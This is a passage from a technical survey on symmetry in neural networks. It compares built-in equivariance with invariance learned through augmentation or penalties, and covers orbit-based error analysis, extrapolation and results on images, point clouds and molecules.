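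The argument for building symmetry in at scale is that a network that has to learn the symmetry uses some of its parameters to represent it, and more data does not free those parameters. The clearest evidence comes from another experiment by Favaro and colleagues, in which networks learn scattering amplitudes, the quantities from which physicists calculate the probabilities of particle collisions. The amplitudes are exactly Lorentz-invariant, and the training targets contain no measurement noise because a program computes them.

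With 100 million training events, the ordinary transformer had a mean squared error of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the equivariant version 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, with about a million parameters each. Data augmentation helped when data were scarce but made no difference to the error with the full dataset, so the remaining gap comes from the network rather than a lack of examples. A version with one learned frame for the whole event, instead of one for each particle, had an error of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

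A plain network whose only inputs were the Lorentz-invariant products of the particles' momenta was exactly invariant, but in a comparison on 10 million events its error was 137 × 10⁻⁵, far worse than the ordinary transformer's. Favaro and colleagues note that this network has to learn from data that exchanging identical particles changes nothing, whereas the transformer has this symmetry built in. The network also had only about 55,000 parameters, so its poor result is not evidence against invariant features in general.

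In jet tagging, the advantage of building in the symmetry is much smaller at scale. Favaro and colleagues built a set of 100 million training jets for telling top-quark jets from others. The equivariant transformer reached an accuracy of 98.18%, and the ordinary one reached 98.09%. ParT, a transformer that uses some Lorentz-invariant features but has no built-in Lorentz symmetry, reached 98.17%. LorentzNet, an equivariant graph network, reached 97.92%. The choice between a transformer and a graph network mattered more than whether the symmetry was built in.

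Built-in symmetry also takes more computation, though how much more depends on the method. On JetClass, training took 15 hours for the ordinary transformer, 31 for the equivariant version with learned frames, 33 for ParT and 166 for L-GATr, an equivariant transformer with specialised layers. L-GATr and the version with learned frames had nearly the same accuracy, 0.865 and 0.864, and ParT had 0.861. Comparing models at equal computation is fairer than comparing them at equal data, and Brehmer and colleagues did this in 2024 for interacting rigid bodies. Their equivariant models did better at every level of computation tested, although augmentation closed the gap in data efficiency when the ordinary models trained for long enough.

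## Invariance under distribution shift: movement along and across orbits

The savings in the previous section mostly depend on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In practice, a network trained on upright objects may be applied to tilted ones, and one trained on small molecules to large ones. Building in rotation symmetry protects the network against the tilt but not against the change in size, as a short argument about orbits shows.

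### The error depends only on the distribution over orbits

Let f be an exactly invariant model. Suppose the labels are exactly invariant too, which means that every input on an orbit has the same distribution of labels. Choose an orbit o and any input x on it. Neither the prediction f(x) nor the distribution of the label depends on which x we chose, so the expected loss at x is a number R(o) that depends only on the orbit. The model's error is the average of this number over the inputs:

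error = ∫ R(o) dμ(o),

where μ is the distribution over orbits. In the definition that *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) gives, the probability of a set of orbits under μ is the probability that a random input lies on one of them. For planar rotation, μ is the distribution of the radius.

If two input distributions have the same μ, the model has the same error on both, however they place the inputs within each orbit. For example, suppose the true function is r² and the model is 3r − 2, which is exact at radii 1 and 2 and off by at most 0.25 in between. If the radii are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and the angles between 0 and 10 degrees, the mean squared error is 1/30, or about 0.033. It is still 1/30 when the angles cover the whole circle. When the radii are spread evenly between 4 and 5 instead, the error is about 81.

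Beck and Ochs (2025), in *Symmetries in PAC-Bayesian Learning*, prove that an invariant model's error equals its error on one representative input per orbit. Their proof covers non-compact groups, such as translations, and input distributions that are not invariant. It assumes that every transformation except the identity changes every input. Augmentation is therefore redundant for an invariant model, because transformed copies of an input have the same representative.

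Beck and Ochs also prove that averaging a non-invariant model over orbits never increases its error when the loss is convex, provided each point of an orbit is weighted by how often the data contain it. In the earlier regression, averaging 3z − 2x over rotations without these weights gave 3z, three times the true function. With them, x is replaced by its average over the data on each orbit, which stays close to z, so the result is close to the true function. The averaged model is still exactly invariant, so its error stays the same when the inputs move along their orbits.

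If an approximately invariant model's output varies by at most δ over any orbit, a shift along orbits raises its root-mean-square error by at most δ. This is because each new input can be paired with an old one on the same orbit. The two inputs have the same label distribution, and the model's predictions for them differ by at most δ. For a network trained with an invariance penalty, the earlier bound on finite changes gives a value for δ, but only if the derivative is small along the whole path between the two inputs.

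### New positions on known orbits

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares five equivariant networks with five ordinary ones on rotation angles absent from training. On average, the ordinary networks were 9.57° worse at unseen angles than at seen ones. The equivariant networks changed by −0.97°, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The networks supply predictions to a planner that chooses actions, and the control loop's performance was independent of orientation only when the planner was also equivariant.

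The labels must have the symmetry too. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) argues that group structure alone lets a learner extend a function from a region to all the orbits through it only if the function respects the symmetry. Other knowledge, such as knowing that the function is linear, can also justify extrapolation.

Sometimes the symmetry moves an input to a place where no real input occurs, so the label there is undefined. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) calls this extrinsic equivariance. In its example, the data lie on a ring and the symmetry is scaling. A scale-invariant model must give the same output for a point on the ring and for its enlarged copy, which lies outside the ring. The paper argues that this constraint can make the boundary between two classes easier to learn.

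The constraint can also hurt, as *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) shows with data arranged in a spiral. For a simpler example with planar rotation, suppose one class lies on the positive horizontal axis at radii 1, 3 and 5, and the other on the negative horizontal axis at radii 2, 4 and 6. The sign of x separates the classes. An invariant model's output depends only on the radius, so it has to change class five times between radius 1 and radius 6. A perfect invariant classifier exists because no orbit contains both classes, but finding it takes more data or a more flexible network. If the objects later arrive turned by 180 degrees, the sign rule misclassifies all of them, while the perfect invariant classifier still makes no errors. A shift along orbits therefore does not increase an invariant model's error, but that error may already have been higher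 than an unconstrained model's before the shift.

### New orbits

When the test data contain new orbits, the distribution over orbits μ changes, and invariance does not limit the error R(o) on an orbit without training data. If every set of orbits is at most C times as probable after the shift as before, the error grows at most C-fold. If the test data include radii that never occurred in training, no finite C exists and this bound does not apply.

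Preparing a model for new orbits means collecting labels on them. Ayres, Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Group-invariant Coresets for Data-efficient Active Learning*, choose which inputs to label by how well they cover the orbit space. Their method repeatedly adds the unlabelled input farthest from everything labelled so far, measuring distance between orbits instead of between points. Suppose (2, 0) is labelled and the candidates are (−2, 0) and (0.5, 0). The ordinary distances are 4 and 1.5, so the usual method would label (−2, 0), which lies on the same circle as (2, 0) and adds nothing. The distances between orbits are 0 and 1.5, so their method labels (0.5, 0).

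They bound the excess error in terms of how closely the labelled orbits cover the pool of inputs, the noise in the labels, and the variation within orbits. In experiments on synthetic scale-invariant data and on images with many rotated copies, their method needed fewer labels to reach a given accuracy than methods that ignore the symmetry. The advantage was largest when the data contained many transformed copies of the same input.

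### A regression that extrapolates along orbits

The thin-strip experiment of Shaw and colleagues, described earlier, tests how well a penalty handles movement along orbits. They used gradient descent to fit a quartic polynomial to f = 2x⁴ − 2x²y² + y⁴ on points with |x| < 4 and |y| < 0.1, then tested it on the square with both coordinates between −3 and 3.

Most of the square lies far from the strip, but every orbit through the square crosses the strip. Each orbit is a closed curve on which f has a constant value c, and it crosses the horizontal axis where 2x⁴ = c. The largest value of f on the square is 162, at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so these crossings lie in the strip, at |x| ≤ 3. For example, (0, 3) and (3, 3) both have f = 81 and share an orbit with (2.52, 0). An exactly invariant model that is correct on the strip is therefore correct on the whole square.

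Evaluating the two polynomials that Shaw and colleagues report at these three points shows what the penalty changes.

| Point | Target | Fit without penalty | Fit with penalty (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.52, 0), inside the strip | 81 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| (0, 3) | 81 | 141.9 | 77.7 |
| (3, 3) | 81 | 290.1 | 77.7 |

Even without the penalty, the fit had a cosine similarity of 0.9999 to the target on the strip, compared with 0.8847 on the square. The penalised fit reached 0.9998 on the square, but it had an error of 4% at (0, 3) and (3, 3), almost entirely because its y⁴ coefficient was 0.9594.

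The penalty works far from the strip because the model is a polynomial. The derivatives of a quartic and the components of the field all have degree at most 3, so X of the fitted polynomial is a polynomial of degree at most 6. If it is zero throughout the strip, it is zero everywhere, because a polynomial that is zero on an open set is zero everywhere. Otto and colleagues also use this fact about polynomials to choose where to evaluate their penalty. The proof is that along any line through a given point inside the strip, the polynomial has one variable and is zero on an interval, so it is zero on the whole line, and these lines cover the plane.

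This argument requires the strip to have some width. If all the points lay on the horizontal axis, where the field is 2x³ ∂y, the penalty would depend only on the derivative with respect to y at y = 0. The terms y² and y⁴ have zero derivative there, so the penalty would not constrain their coefficients.

In a narrow strip, the penalty is only weakly sensitive to an error in the y⁴ coefficient. With Shaw and colleagues' published coefficients, the mean squared derivative on the strip is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, but the fit changes from 81.0 to 77.7 along the orbit. The data loss is far less sensitive, since an error in this coefficient adds nearly five million times as much to the mean squared derivative as to the mean squared error.

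This also limits what the experiment shows. The targets contain no noise, so an exact least-squares fit would recover f without any penalty. Shaw and colleagues set that method aside because it is not generally available in machine learning. The penalty therefore helped gradient descent find a function that the data already determined. With noisy targets, the penalty would also help constrain the y⁴ coefficient, which data from the strip would leave almost undetermined.

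The spring experiment of Otto and colleagues, described earlier, also relies on the model class. Rotating the system about the vertical axis takes the vertical plane of the training data to other vertical planes, so test states in which the masses do not all lie in one such plane are on new orbits. Generalising to these states requires both symmetry, which transfers the behaviour learned for the x direction to the y direction, and the linearity of the model, which allows the two to be added.

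### The same data with a flexible network

A neural network can have zero penalty throughout the strip and still be wrong outside it. Add to the correct function one hidden unit of the usual kind:

f + 10 · max(0, y − 0.1).

The extra unit is zero on the strip, so the data loss and the penalty are both zero there. At (0, 3), the output is 110 instead of 81. Training would not correct this, because a unit that is inactive at every training point receives no gradient from either term of the loss. Its weights stay at their random initial values unless something else, such as weight decay, shrinks them.

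Planar rotation gives an example with new orbits. Let the target be r², let the training radii run from 0 to 2, and consider

g = r² + φ(r)x,

where φ is zero for r up to 2 and arbitrary beyond. Since φ(r) is invariant and X(x) = −y, the derivative is

X(g) = −φ(r)y,

which is zero at every training point. With φ(r) = (r − 2)² beyond radius 2, the value of g is 70 at (5, 0) and −20 at (−5, 0), where the target is 25 at both points. No penalty weight γ removes this error, because γ multiplies zero.

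A network's behaviour beyond its training data depends on its architecture, initial weights and training process. Networks often vary smoothly there, in which case the invariance encouraged by a penalty at the training points may extend some distance past them, but the penalty does not guarantee this.

### Penalty points away from the data

The penalty needs no labels, so in their polynomial experiments Otto and colleagues draw its points separately from the labelled points. In the 30-variable problem described earlier, 496 points are enough, one for each coefficient. Almost any choice of points works because the functions are polynomials, but for a network the choice of points determines where the invariance holds.

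A correct value on the strip extends to a test point only if the network's derivative along the orbit is small over the whole path between them. Sampling the penalty only on the test square does not ensure this, because the orbit through (0, 3) leaves the square, rising to a height of 3.57 on both sides before it comes down to the strip. A network could therefore be exactly invariant within the square and correct on the strip but wrong near (0, 3), with the whole change taking place above the square.

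Moving the training points along the flow, as data augmentation does, solves this problem because the moved points cover the whole of each orbit. Moving the points requires solving the flow's differential equations numerically for the quartic field, but only drawing a random angle for rotations.

A finite sample can't cover an unbounded orbit, so someone has to choose how far along it to sample, as Hebbar and colleagues did for their boosts. The symmetry may also fail at the new points, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and the penalty then trains the network to be invariant where it shouldn't be.

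Even a penalty enforced everywhere leaves the values on new orbits open. In the rotation example, penalty points at radii above 2 would force φ to zero. But the function

r² + 5 · max(0, r − 2)²

is exactly invariant, fits all the training data and equals 70 at radius 5, where the target is 25. Ruling it out takes labels at larger radii or some knowledge of how the target depends on r.

### Which features determine behaviour off the data

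Invariant features avoid the problem of where to place penalty points. For the quartic field, f itself is the only independent invariant, so the network has the form F(f). Its input is 81 at both (3, 3) and (2.52, 0), so it gives the same output at both points. The strip covers values of f from 0 to 512, and the test square only includes values up to 162, so the network interpolates throughout the square. The comparison favours the features, though, because the invariant is also the target here and F only has to learn the identity function.

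Equivalent features can lead to very different predictions on new orbits. Suppose the strip covered only |x| below 2, so that f was at most 32 in training. The inputs f, √f and log f are all invariant, and each separates the orbits away from the origin. Suppose also that the network fits the training data perfectly and extrapolates in a straight line, as a network of max(0, ·) units eventually does. At (3, 0), where the target is 162, the three inputs lead to these predictions.

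| Input to the network | Prediction at f = 162 |
|---|---|
| f | 162 |
| √f | 112 |
| log f | 84 |

The vector field cannot settle this choice, since it annihilates all three features.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on sin x for x between −π and π, using either x or the pair sin x and cos x as input, and tested it between π and 3π. The relative error on the training range was 0.3% in both cases. On the test range, it was 155.9% with x as input and 0.3% with sin x and cos x.

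Sine and cosine are invariant under the discrete symmetry x → x + 2π. Every test input shares an orbit with a training input, so a network that uses sine and cosine as features interpolates where it would otherwise extrapolate.

Other features are correct but leave the test inputs on new orbits. For example, taking logarithms of both x and the target x² makes the relation a straight line. With x between 1 and 2 in training and between 2 and 10 in testing, a straight-line fit to the logarithms had a test error of 3.2%, but a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. The logarithm of x runs from 0 to 0.69 in training and up to 2.30 in testing, so the network still had to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues found the same pattern with the orbital periods of real exoplanets, with errors of 3.8% for the straight-line fit and 60.9% for the network.

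The error is provably zero on every test distribution if the target is a function of the features everywhere and training recovers that function exactly. A flexible network can recover the function only at feature values that the training data cover, whereas a linear model can recover it from a few points. Covering the feature space takes many examples when there are many features. Networks given the correct sines and cosines as inputs needed about 4ᵈ training examples to extrapolate periodic functions of d coordinates.

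Slightly wrong features can be hard to detect from the training data. When Aguilar and colleagues gave the sines and cosines a frequency 10% too low, the root-mean-square error outside the training range rose from 0.008 to 0.258, while the error inside it fell from 0.008 to 0.004. Supplying the correct features for only some of four interacting coordinates gave errors between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353 for the raw inputs.

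They also bound how often any method can correctly choose between two candidate functions using only data from the training range. With 200 examples, noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a root-mean-square difference of 0.071 between the functions, no method can be right more than 84% of the time under both candidates.

They recommend validating on data just outside the training range. In 300 trials with sin x, this picked the sine and cosine features every time, while ordinary cross-validation picked them in 81.3% of trials and otherwise chose polynomials. For invariant features, the corresponding test holds out the outermost orbits instead of random points. In the shortened strip, one could train on values of f up to 20 and validate at 32. Linear extrapolation from 20 gives 32 with f as the input, 30.6 with √f and 29.4 with log f, so f already has the lowest error on the held-out orbits,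 and it is also the right feature at 162.

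## How learned invariance holds up on unfamiliar data

Unlike built-in invariance, invariance learned from augmentation or a penalty is not guaranteed to hold on data that differs from the training data. Only experiments can show how often it holds there, and experiments since 2018 have given different answers.

### Photographs shifted by one pixel

Designers of convolutional networks long expected small image shifts not to affect the output, because each layer treats every position alike and training uses randomly cropped copies of each photograph. Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested this in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* on six networks trained on ImageNet. They shifted each of 1,000 photographs not used in training by one pixel and counted how often the most probable class changed.

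One version of the test cut a random square out of each photograph and resized it to the network's input size, as the training procedure does, and then moved the square by one pixel. The predictions of three networks changed for 6% to 7% of the photographs. Another version shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it there by one pixel. The same three networks' predictions changed for 18% to 20% of the photographs. The highest rate across all the networks and versions was about 30%, although people cannot see the difference between the two images.

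The architecture does not prevent this because these networks discard positions as they go deeper, such as by keeping only every second one. One of the six keeps one position in 60 along each axis, so it is exactly invariant to only one shift in 3,600. Blurring before discarding positions would solve the problem in a linear network, but activation functions can bring it back. For example, blurring a row of seven pixels with a single bright pixel at position 4 gives (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0), and moving the bright pixel to position 3 gives (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0). Keeping every second value, starting with the first, leaves (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both sum to 8. After the activation max(0, v − 5), the sums are 0 and 1. Networks with built-in blurring still changed their answer for about 15% of the small photographs on black backgrounds.

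Augmentation could in principle teach the network invariance that its architecture does not provide, but Azulay and Weiss found that it did so mainly for familiar images. They scored how typical each test image was by comparing the network's internal features for it with those for its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the most typical images but changed it for nearly 30% of the least typical ones, even though all the test images were crops of the kind used in training. The probability of the leading class also moved more for atypical images, so near-ties between two classes do not explain the effect.

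ImageNet photographs mostly show an object in the centre at a standard size, so a network can fit them by being invariant only for such images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, training with a wider range of sizes and positions made a network more stable mainly within that range. A network that discarded no positions was exactly invariant for every image, including those at sizes absent from its training, and was about as accurate as one that discarded some.

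### Rotations learned on digits and tested on clothes

In *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) changed the whole dataset between training and testing. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST digits or on FashionMNIST, which contains small clothing images in the same format, and augmented both with quarter turns. They measured invariance error as the variance of the network's output across an image's four orientations. Quarter turns move pixels exactly onto other pixels, so interpolation adds nothing to this variance.

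The variance was low on new images from the training dataset. For the network trained on digits, the variance on clothes rose during training while the variance on digits fell. On the unfamiliar dataset, the variance also differed more between training runs. Part of the rise may be due to scale, because outputs usually grow during training, which increases their variance. But the invariance had clearly not carried over to the unfamiliar data.

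Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, reached a milder conclusion. They trained convolutional networks to over 98% accuracy on randomly rotated digits from 0 to 8, and compared them with untrained networks and with networks whose layers are equivariant to 45-degree rotations. The test data ranged from corrupted versions of familiar images to images from different domains. They measured invariance error as the average distance between the output for each of an image's eight rotated copies and the mean of those outputs.

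They applied this measure to the features just before the final layer and to the class probabilities. For the features, they divided it by the typical distance between different images. By this measure, the augmented networks came close to the equivariant ones on unfamiliar data, and both were far more invariant than the untrained networks. For the class probabilities, the untrained networks were the most invariant, followed by the equivariant ones and then the augmented ones. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that an untrained network hardly responds to its input, so its probabilities barely change when the image rotates. They conclude that invariance learned from augmentation generalises mildly, and that equivariant architectures may be safer where invariance is critical.

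### What each measure detects

Different measures can rank the same two failures in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each of two classes and then converts the logits into probabilities. The table compares two ways the logits might change when the input rotates.

| Logits before → after rotation | Half the squared distance between logits | Divergence between probabilities | Does the answer change? |
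|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) → (4, 0) | 18 | 0.018 | no |
| (0.1, 0) → (0, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.005 | yes |

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. The first change is 1,800 times as large as the second in logit distance, but only the second alters the classification, so a count of changed answers, like Azulay and Weiss's, includes only the second.

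In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2023), Gruver and colleagues measure the rate of change instead of the change itself, so they don't need to choose a rotation angle. For a network with an invariant output, their Lie derivative is the X(f) of earlier sections. For an output that should rotate with the input, they rotate it back before differentiating. Across hundreds of image models, they found that larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and that many failures came from aliasing, the effect in the bright-pixel example.

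Like the penalty that minimises it, the Lie derivative does not limit the change over a large rotation or on other images.

### Penalised networks under drift

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues applied several measures to the same networks in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023). They trained small fully connected networks on MNIST without the digit 9, with either quarter turns or three cyclic sideways shifts as the symmetry. They trained every network on augmented data. One version used only augmentation, another added a penalty on the squared distance between the logits of an image and those of its transformed copy, and a third had invariance built in through weight-tying, which applies the same weights to every transformed copy and pools the results.

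Besides the logits, they compared saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a decision. They first turned the maps back to a common orientation, so a similarity of 1 means that the network relied on the same parts of the image in every orientation.

| Symmetry | Network | Accuracy | Logit error | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turns | Augmentation only | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
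| Quarter turns | With penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Quarter turns | Weight-tying | 94.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| Sideways shifts | Augmentation only | 96.2% | 50.8 | 0.57 |
| Sideways shifts | With penalty | 93.1% | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Sideways shifts | Weight-tying | 96.6% | 0 | 1.00 |

The network trained with augmentation alone classified rotated digits almost as well as the weight-tied one, but it used largely separate features for each orientation. Its internal features for two orientations of the same digit could be far apart, because the data loss only requires both to fall within the region for the correct class.

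To simulate drift, Moskalev and colleagues mixed the digits with images of clothing in increasing proportions. With augmentation alone, the predicted probabilities for an image and its transformed copy diverged quickly, even under slight drift. The divergence stayed low for the penalised and weight-tied networks, even under substantial drift. This is the clearest evidence that an invariance penalty can carry over to unfamiliar images, although the networks had only 230,000 parameters and the symmetry groups had only four and three elements.

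The penalty for quarter turns made the network more invariant but lowered its accuracy by 6.1 points. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the loss to spectral decay, meaning that the penalty makes the network less sensitive to every change of input, not only to the symmetry. Their proof for a linear network Wx does not show this. It considers one input x and its transformed copy Gx, and under the penalty alone W loses its component along x − Gx and keeps the rest. An invariant W has no such component, so the penalty would not change it. The evidence for a general loss of sensitivity therefore comes from experiments, in which the penalised networks responded less strongly to the input changes that affected them most. Removing only the non-invariant directions could have the same effect.

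The weight-tied network is both invariant and accurate on this task, so invariance itself did not cause the loss of accuracy. The size of the penalty weight probably contributed, because Moskalev and colleagues raised it until the saliency similarity reached 0.95. A smaller weight might have preserved more accuracy but produced less invariance.

Their accuracy results under drift also differ from their invariance results. The weight-tied networks kept a larger share of their original accuracy than those trained with augmentation alone. The penalised network also did so for sideways shifts, but not for quarter turns, even though its invariance had held up.

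*Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result from a different kind of model. Its autoencoder compresses an image into ten numbers and a rotation angle, then reconstructs the image from both. Because the angle is separate, the ten numbers don't need to encode orientation. The researchers trained the model on the digits 0 to 4, then used the ten numbers to decide whether two images of the digits 5 to 9 were rotated copies of each other. The method worked well on the new digits, and also when they trained on digits and tested on clothes or the reverse.

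This model's design provides some of the invariance that other models have to learn through augmentation. The test is also lenient, because it compares rotated copies of one image with images from different classes. The model can pass even if the ten numbers change noticeably with rotation, as long as they change more between classes.

### Does rotating one class help with another?

Suppose a network sees some classes at every orientation in training and others at only a few. If it had learned rotation as a general rule, it would recognise those other classes at the missing orientations. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) analyses this case for networks in the limit of infinite width, where training is equivalent to kernel regression. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on a fixed measure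 of similarity between inputs, called the kernel.

A small example shows how such a network treats a missing orientation. Let image A have the label 1 and image B the label −1, and let the training set contain both at all four quarter turns, except that upright A is missing. Two copies of the same image have similarity a if they are a quarter turn apart and b if they are a half turn apart. Suppose the similarity between a copy of A and a copy of B is q times what it would be for two copies of the same image in those orientations. Let W be the prediction for upright A from the other three copies of A alone. With B included, kernel regression predicts

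W − q(1 − W).

Training on B in every orientation therefore lowers the prediction for upright A, because upright B resembles upright A and pulls the prediction towards its own label. With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and q = 0.8, W is 0.38 and the prediction is −0.11, the wrong class. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, W is 0.82 and the prediction is 0.68, the right one. The network succeeds only when rotating an image changes it little, as measured by the kernel, compared with changing its class.

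Perin and Deny derive a general condition of this kind for finite groups, which depends on how well the kernel separates the classes and how densely each orbit fills the space. They found that ordinary fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks failed on versions of rotated MNIST with missing orientations, as the theory predicts. They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not contain. However, the theory assumes that the kernel stays fixed during training. Networks of finite width can learn new features, so the theory does not rule out that some of them learn invariant features.

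### Molecular models on familiar molecules

Recent work on molecules has made the case for learned symmetry much stronger. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) measured what share of a model's loss comes from imperfect symmetry. Their models predict quantities that should rotate with the molecule, such as forces. They rotate the molecule, run the model, rotate the prediction back and average the results over many rotations. The average is exactly equivariant. For squared error, the loss is the error of this average plus the variance around it, as in the split described earlier for invariant functions. The share they report is the variance divided by the loss, and five to ten rotations per molecule are usually enough to estimate it.

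They measured it on held-out molecules for three models without built-in equivariance, trained with rotated copies where that is standard. The share was at most 2% for all three within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps.

| Model and task | Training examples | Share of loss after the early drop | Share later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EScAIP, forces on atoms | 950,000 | 0.1% | 0.006% at the end |
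| Proteína, generating protein backbones | 225,000 | below 1% | up to about 6% after 1 million steps |
| VoxMol, removing noise from atomic densities | 1.1 million | 2% | 5% to 10% after 50,000 steps |

The later increases in the equivariance error's share of the loss do not mean that the models were losing their symmetry. In VoxMol, for example, the share rose because the equivariance error levelled off while the rest of the loss kept falling. However, when Shen and colleagues trained EScAIP on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, the model overfitted and the equivariance error itself grew again after the early drop.

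They explain the speed by the shape of the loss. Near the start of training, the condition number (the ratio of largest to smallest curvature) of the equivariance part was smaller than that of the rest by a factor of about 1,000 for EScAIP, 100 for Proteína and 10 for VoxMol. Gradient descent makes faster progress when the condition number is small. EScAIP also had less to learn than the others, because its internal features are already invariant to rotation. It computes the three components of each force with three separate weight vectors and becomes exactly equivariant when those vectors are equal.

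The 2% is a share of the squared error, so the model's output departs from its own average over rotations by about 14% of its typical error (the square root of 0.02 is 0.14). Averaging the model over rotations at test time removes this part of the loss but requires several runs per molecule. The 2% also does not measure how well a model with built-in symmetry would have done after training from scratch. In the scattering-amplitude experiment described earlier, such a model was far more accurate.

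None of these measurements tests the models on unfamiliar data, because the held-out molecules came from the same datasets as the training molecules. VoxMol's features are a reason not to assume that the result carries over. Its output was nearly equivariant, but its internal features were neither invariant nor equivariant. The cosine similarity between the features of two orientations of one molecule was 0.64, only slightly above the 0.58 between different molecules. As with the fully connected networks on digits, the symmetry of the output did not come from symmetric features.

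### Orientations and sizes outside the training range

Other experiments keep the kind of object fixed and test transformations missing from the training data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, whose planning results appeared earlier, also measured one-step prediction in world models, which predict how a scene changes after an action. In the two simulated tasks below, the training data covered a 90-degree range of orientations. The third task used recordings of a real robot arm that mostly pointed downwards. The results give the error at unseen orientations divided by the error at seen ones, using the worst unseen orientation for the simulated tasks and the average over random rotations for the robot data.

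| Task | Equivariant network | Ordinary network, no augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block in the plane | 1.00 | 12.7 |
| Point clouds in space | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Robot-arm recordings | 1.000 | 11.4 |

The ratio of 1 follows from the architecture, so it confirms that the code is correct. The more useful result is how badly the ordinary networks failed. They had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters as the equivariant ones, and on the robot data they were nearly as accurate at familiar orientations, with an error of 0.004 against 0.003. However, they could not have learned the symmetry, because they were trained without rotated copies or a penalty. With augmentation over all rotations, their ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46.

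In a version of the pushing task, the ordinary network still predicted the pusher's position fairly well at unseen orientations, because that motion is nearly linear and linear rules extrapolate. But its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33, where 1 is the error of predicting no change.

A model with a ratio of 1 can still be inaccurate. On the point clouds, the equivariant network had an error of 0.23 on this scale at every orientation, which is only moderately good. The ordinary network's error rose from 0.31 to 5.28.

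In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on point clouds of household objects, with a limited number of transformed copies of each. The training transformations were small, and the test transformations were larger, with no overlap between the two ranges. The symmetries were rotation (with and without reflection), translation and change of scale. They measured invariance error as the divergence between the class probabilities the network predicted for the original object and for the transformed one.

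The transformer stayed approximately invariant beyond its training range for all of these symmetries. Every architecture tested handled changes of scale easily, and translation was the hardest symmetry. DeepSets, a simpler network that processes each point separately before pooling, did little better than guessing on large translations. PointNet, which has modules for aligning its input, was slightly more accurate than the transformer on rotations, but the transformer had a smaller invariance error on translations.

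Santos-Escriche and colleagues then looked for the computations responsible. In a transformer, attention weights determine how much each point's representation draws on the others. These weights depend on scores of the form xᵢ·Bxⱼ, where B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity, the scores are proportional to the dot products xᵢ·xⱼ, which rotation doesn't change. In the trained network, the attention weights hardly changed when an unseen object rotated.

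For translation, the attention of all points tended to concentrate on one point, and the result opposed each point's own coordinates, as it would if the network subtracted a landmark. Subtracting a landmark removes the effect of translation because differences between points do not change when the whole object moves. For scale, the network can use a standard normalisation step that subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

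These mechanisms explain why invariance can extend beyond the training range. A network that has learned to subtract a landmark has in effect built an invariant feature, and the subtraction works for a shift of any size as long as the attention keeps selecting the same point. But a network with separate features for each orientation has no features that apply to an orientation or object it has not seen. The evidence for these mechanisms comes mostly from activation patterns and simplified networks, and the transformers had only two blocks with one attention head each.

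### Why the experiments disagree

Most of the good results come from tests on familiar kinds of objects, and most of the poor ones from tests on unfamiliar kinds. The previous section's distinction between moving along known orbits and meeting new ones explains much of this difference. Santos-Escriche and colleagues moved objects of familiar classes further along their orbits, whereas Lyle and colleagues switched from digits to clothes, which introduced new orbits. But the distinction doesn't explain every result. Ordinary world models failed on known orbits because their training gave no information about rotation, and the penalised networks of Moskalev and colleagues stayed invariant on new orbits.

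Learned invariance depends on how closely an image resembles the training data, even when the transformation is tiny. Azulay and Weiss always shifted images by one pixel, but the share of answers that changed ranged from almost zero to nearly 30%, depending on how typical the images were. Moskalev and colleagues also found that invariance learned from augmentation began to fail after a slight drift in the data, long before the images had changed from digits to clothes.

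The size of the group seems to matter less than whether the network's own operations can easily produce the invariants. Changes of scale form an unbounded group but were easy to learn, whereas the invariance that Lyle and colleagues trained for quarter turns, a group of only four elements, did not carry over to new images. Santos-Escriche and colleagues found that the transformer learned translation, rotation and scale from few transformed copies, needed more for combinations of them, and did worst with general linear and affine maps, even with many copies. Those maps preserve neither angles nor ratios of lengths in different directions, so the dot products that attention relies on help little.

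Different measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. Kvinge and colleagues found that augmented networks looked nearly as invariant as equivariant ones in their internal features, but less invariant than untrained ones in their class probabilities. Moskalev and colleagues found that accuracy suggested augmentation had worked, but the logits and saliency maps showed that the decision process depended on orientation. A low invariance error is therefore informative only alongside evidence that the network responds to differences that matter.

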